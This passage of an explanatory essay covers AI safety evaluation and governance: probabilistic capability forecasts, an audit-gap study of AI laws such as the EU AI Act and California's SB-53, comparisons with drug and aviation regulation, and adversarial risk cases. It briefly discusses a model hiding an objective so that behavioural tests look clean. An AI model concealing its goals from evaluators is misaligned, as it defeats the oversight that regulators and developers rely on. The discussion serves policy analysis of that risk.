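Apollo Research is more hopeful. It accepts that testers can never guarantee that a model lacks a capability, whatever methods people invent, but it expects a more mature science of evaluation to produce probabilistic forecasts. Testers might spend $1 million drawing out a model's abilities, study how the results improved with effort, and predict what a determined group could achieve with the same model and another $1 million in four years' time. If the upper end of the forecast's 95% range exceeded a danger threshold, the developer would add safeguards.

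Such forecasts would be an improvement, and testers could check them against later results. They would support a moderate safety claim, but even if they were well calibrated, about one model in 40 would turn out more capable than the upper end of its forecast range. To confirm from experience that forecasts are wrong less than once in a million times, testers would need about three million forecasts, and there will never be that many frontier models.

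Lawmakers, meanwhile, have started to ask for evidence of the strongest claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. They rank access to an AI system on a five-step scale, from seeing only its behaviour, through documentation and partial access to its internals, up to full access and then to verifiers embedded by the state. For each instrument they compare two levels:

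- *A*, the access that someone would need to check the evidence the instrument accepts
- *V*, the access that independent evaluators can routinely get

When *A* is higher than *V*, they call the difference the *audit gap*. All seven instruments that they discuss in detail have one. They judge that better access arrangements could close the gap for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. California's SB-53 does worse, because verifying its claims about catastrophic risk would require access that no independent evaluator has at scale. An earlier California bill, SB-1047, would have required a safety determination by a third party, but the governor vetoed it and SB-53 dropped the requirement. Singapore's AI Verify does best, because many of its claims concern ordinary properties that outsiders can test.

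The rankings involve judgement. A company may be able to comply with a law by submitting documents even if nobody can verify the claims in them, but Seth and Sankarapu say they are assessing verification, not legal compliance. They consider behavioural tests often adequate for measuring bias, robustness or a narrow ability. But they object to using these tests as proof that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that successfully hides one produces the same test record as a model that has none. They want evaluators to have access to evidence from inside the model as well, but concede that the methods for interpreting it aren't mature enough to provide that proof.

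### The comparison with drugs and cars

One objection is that society doesn't demand proof of safety elsewhere. If nobody dies of a side effect in a drug trial with 3,000 patients, the rule of three shows only that the drug kills fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, the trial can't rule out nearly 10,000 deaths. Cars that pass their crash tests still kill people every day. Delay also does harm, because patients die while they wait for a good drug, and holding back a useful AI model for years would leave people worse off.

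The reply works for most AI harms, because developers don't need a strong safety claim to release a chatbot that sometimes gives bad cooking advice.

The comparison with drugs fails for catastrophes. Drug deaths come one at a time, so doctors can report them and a regulator can withdraw the drug after the first few dozen. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling a pandemic that kills ten million people. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but it has a 99% chance of causing none in a century. There would be no early deaths to prompt a recall, and most of the victims would never have used the model. AI developers also face users who look for ways to use a model to harm other people, a problem drug companies don't have with patients.

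Regulators of dangerous products require more than test results. Barrett's team points out that aviation, carmaking, nuclear power and medical devices all require assurance about the organisation as well as the product. A company has to control changes to its designs, employ competent safety staff, and give somebody the authority to stop a release. If a developer doesn't control changes to a model, a test result for one version may not apply to the next. CrowdStrike's product, for example, had been in use for years before an update crashed it.

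Aviation regulators also specify how much evidence a given danger requires. They use a *risk matrix*, a grid with five levels of severity and five of probability, in which the worst outcomes are acceptable only if they are extremely improbable. Clymer and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, along with continuous monitoring and the power to revoke a model's certificate when new evidence undermines its safety case. If society holds AI to the same standard as aircraft, the claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe needs the strongest evidence.

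Even a formal safety case can give false comfort. After the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that reviewers would look for possible failures. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a risk case against each AI system and that the regulator hear both sides, as in a trial.

Time is an obstacle to this. Barrett's team, working one day a week, took three months to criticize DeepMind's case, which was meant to cover new models for only four months. Six people working full-time could have done the same work in about three weeks, but this would still have been a single round of criticism with no answer from the developer. New models can also arrive in less than four months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after Astra.
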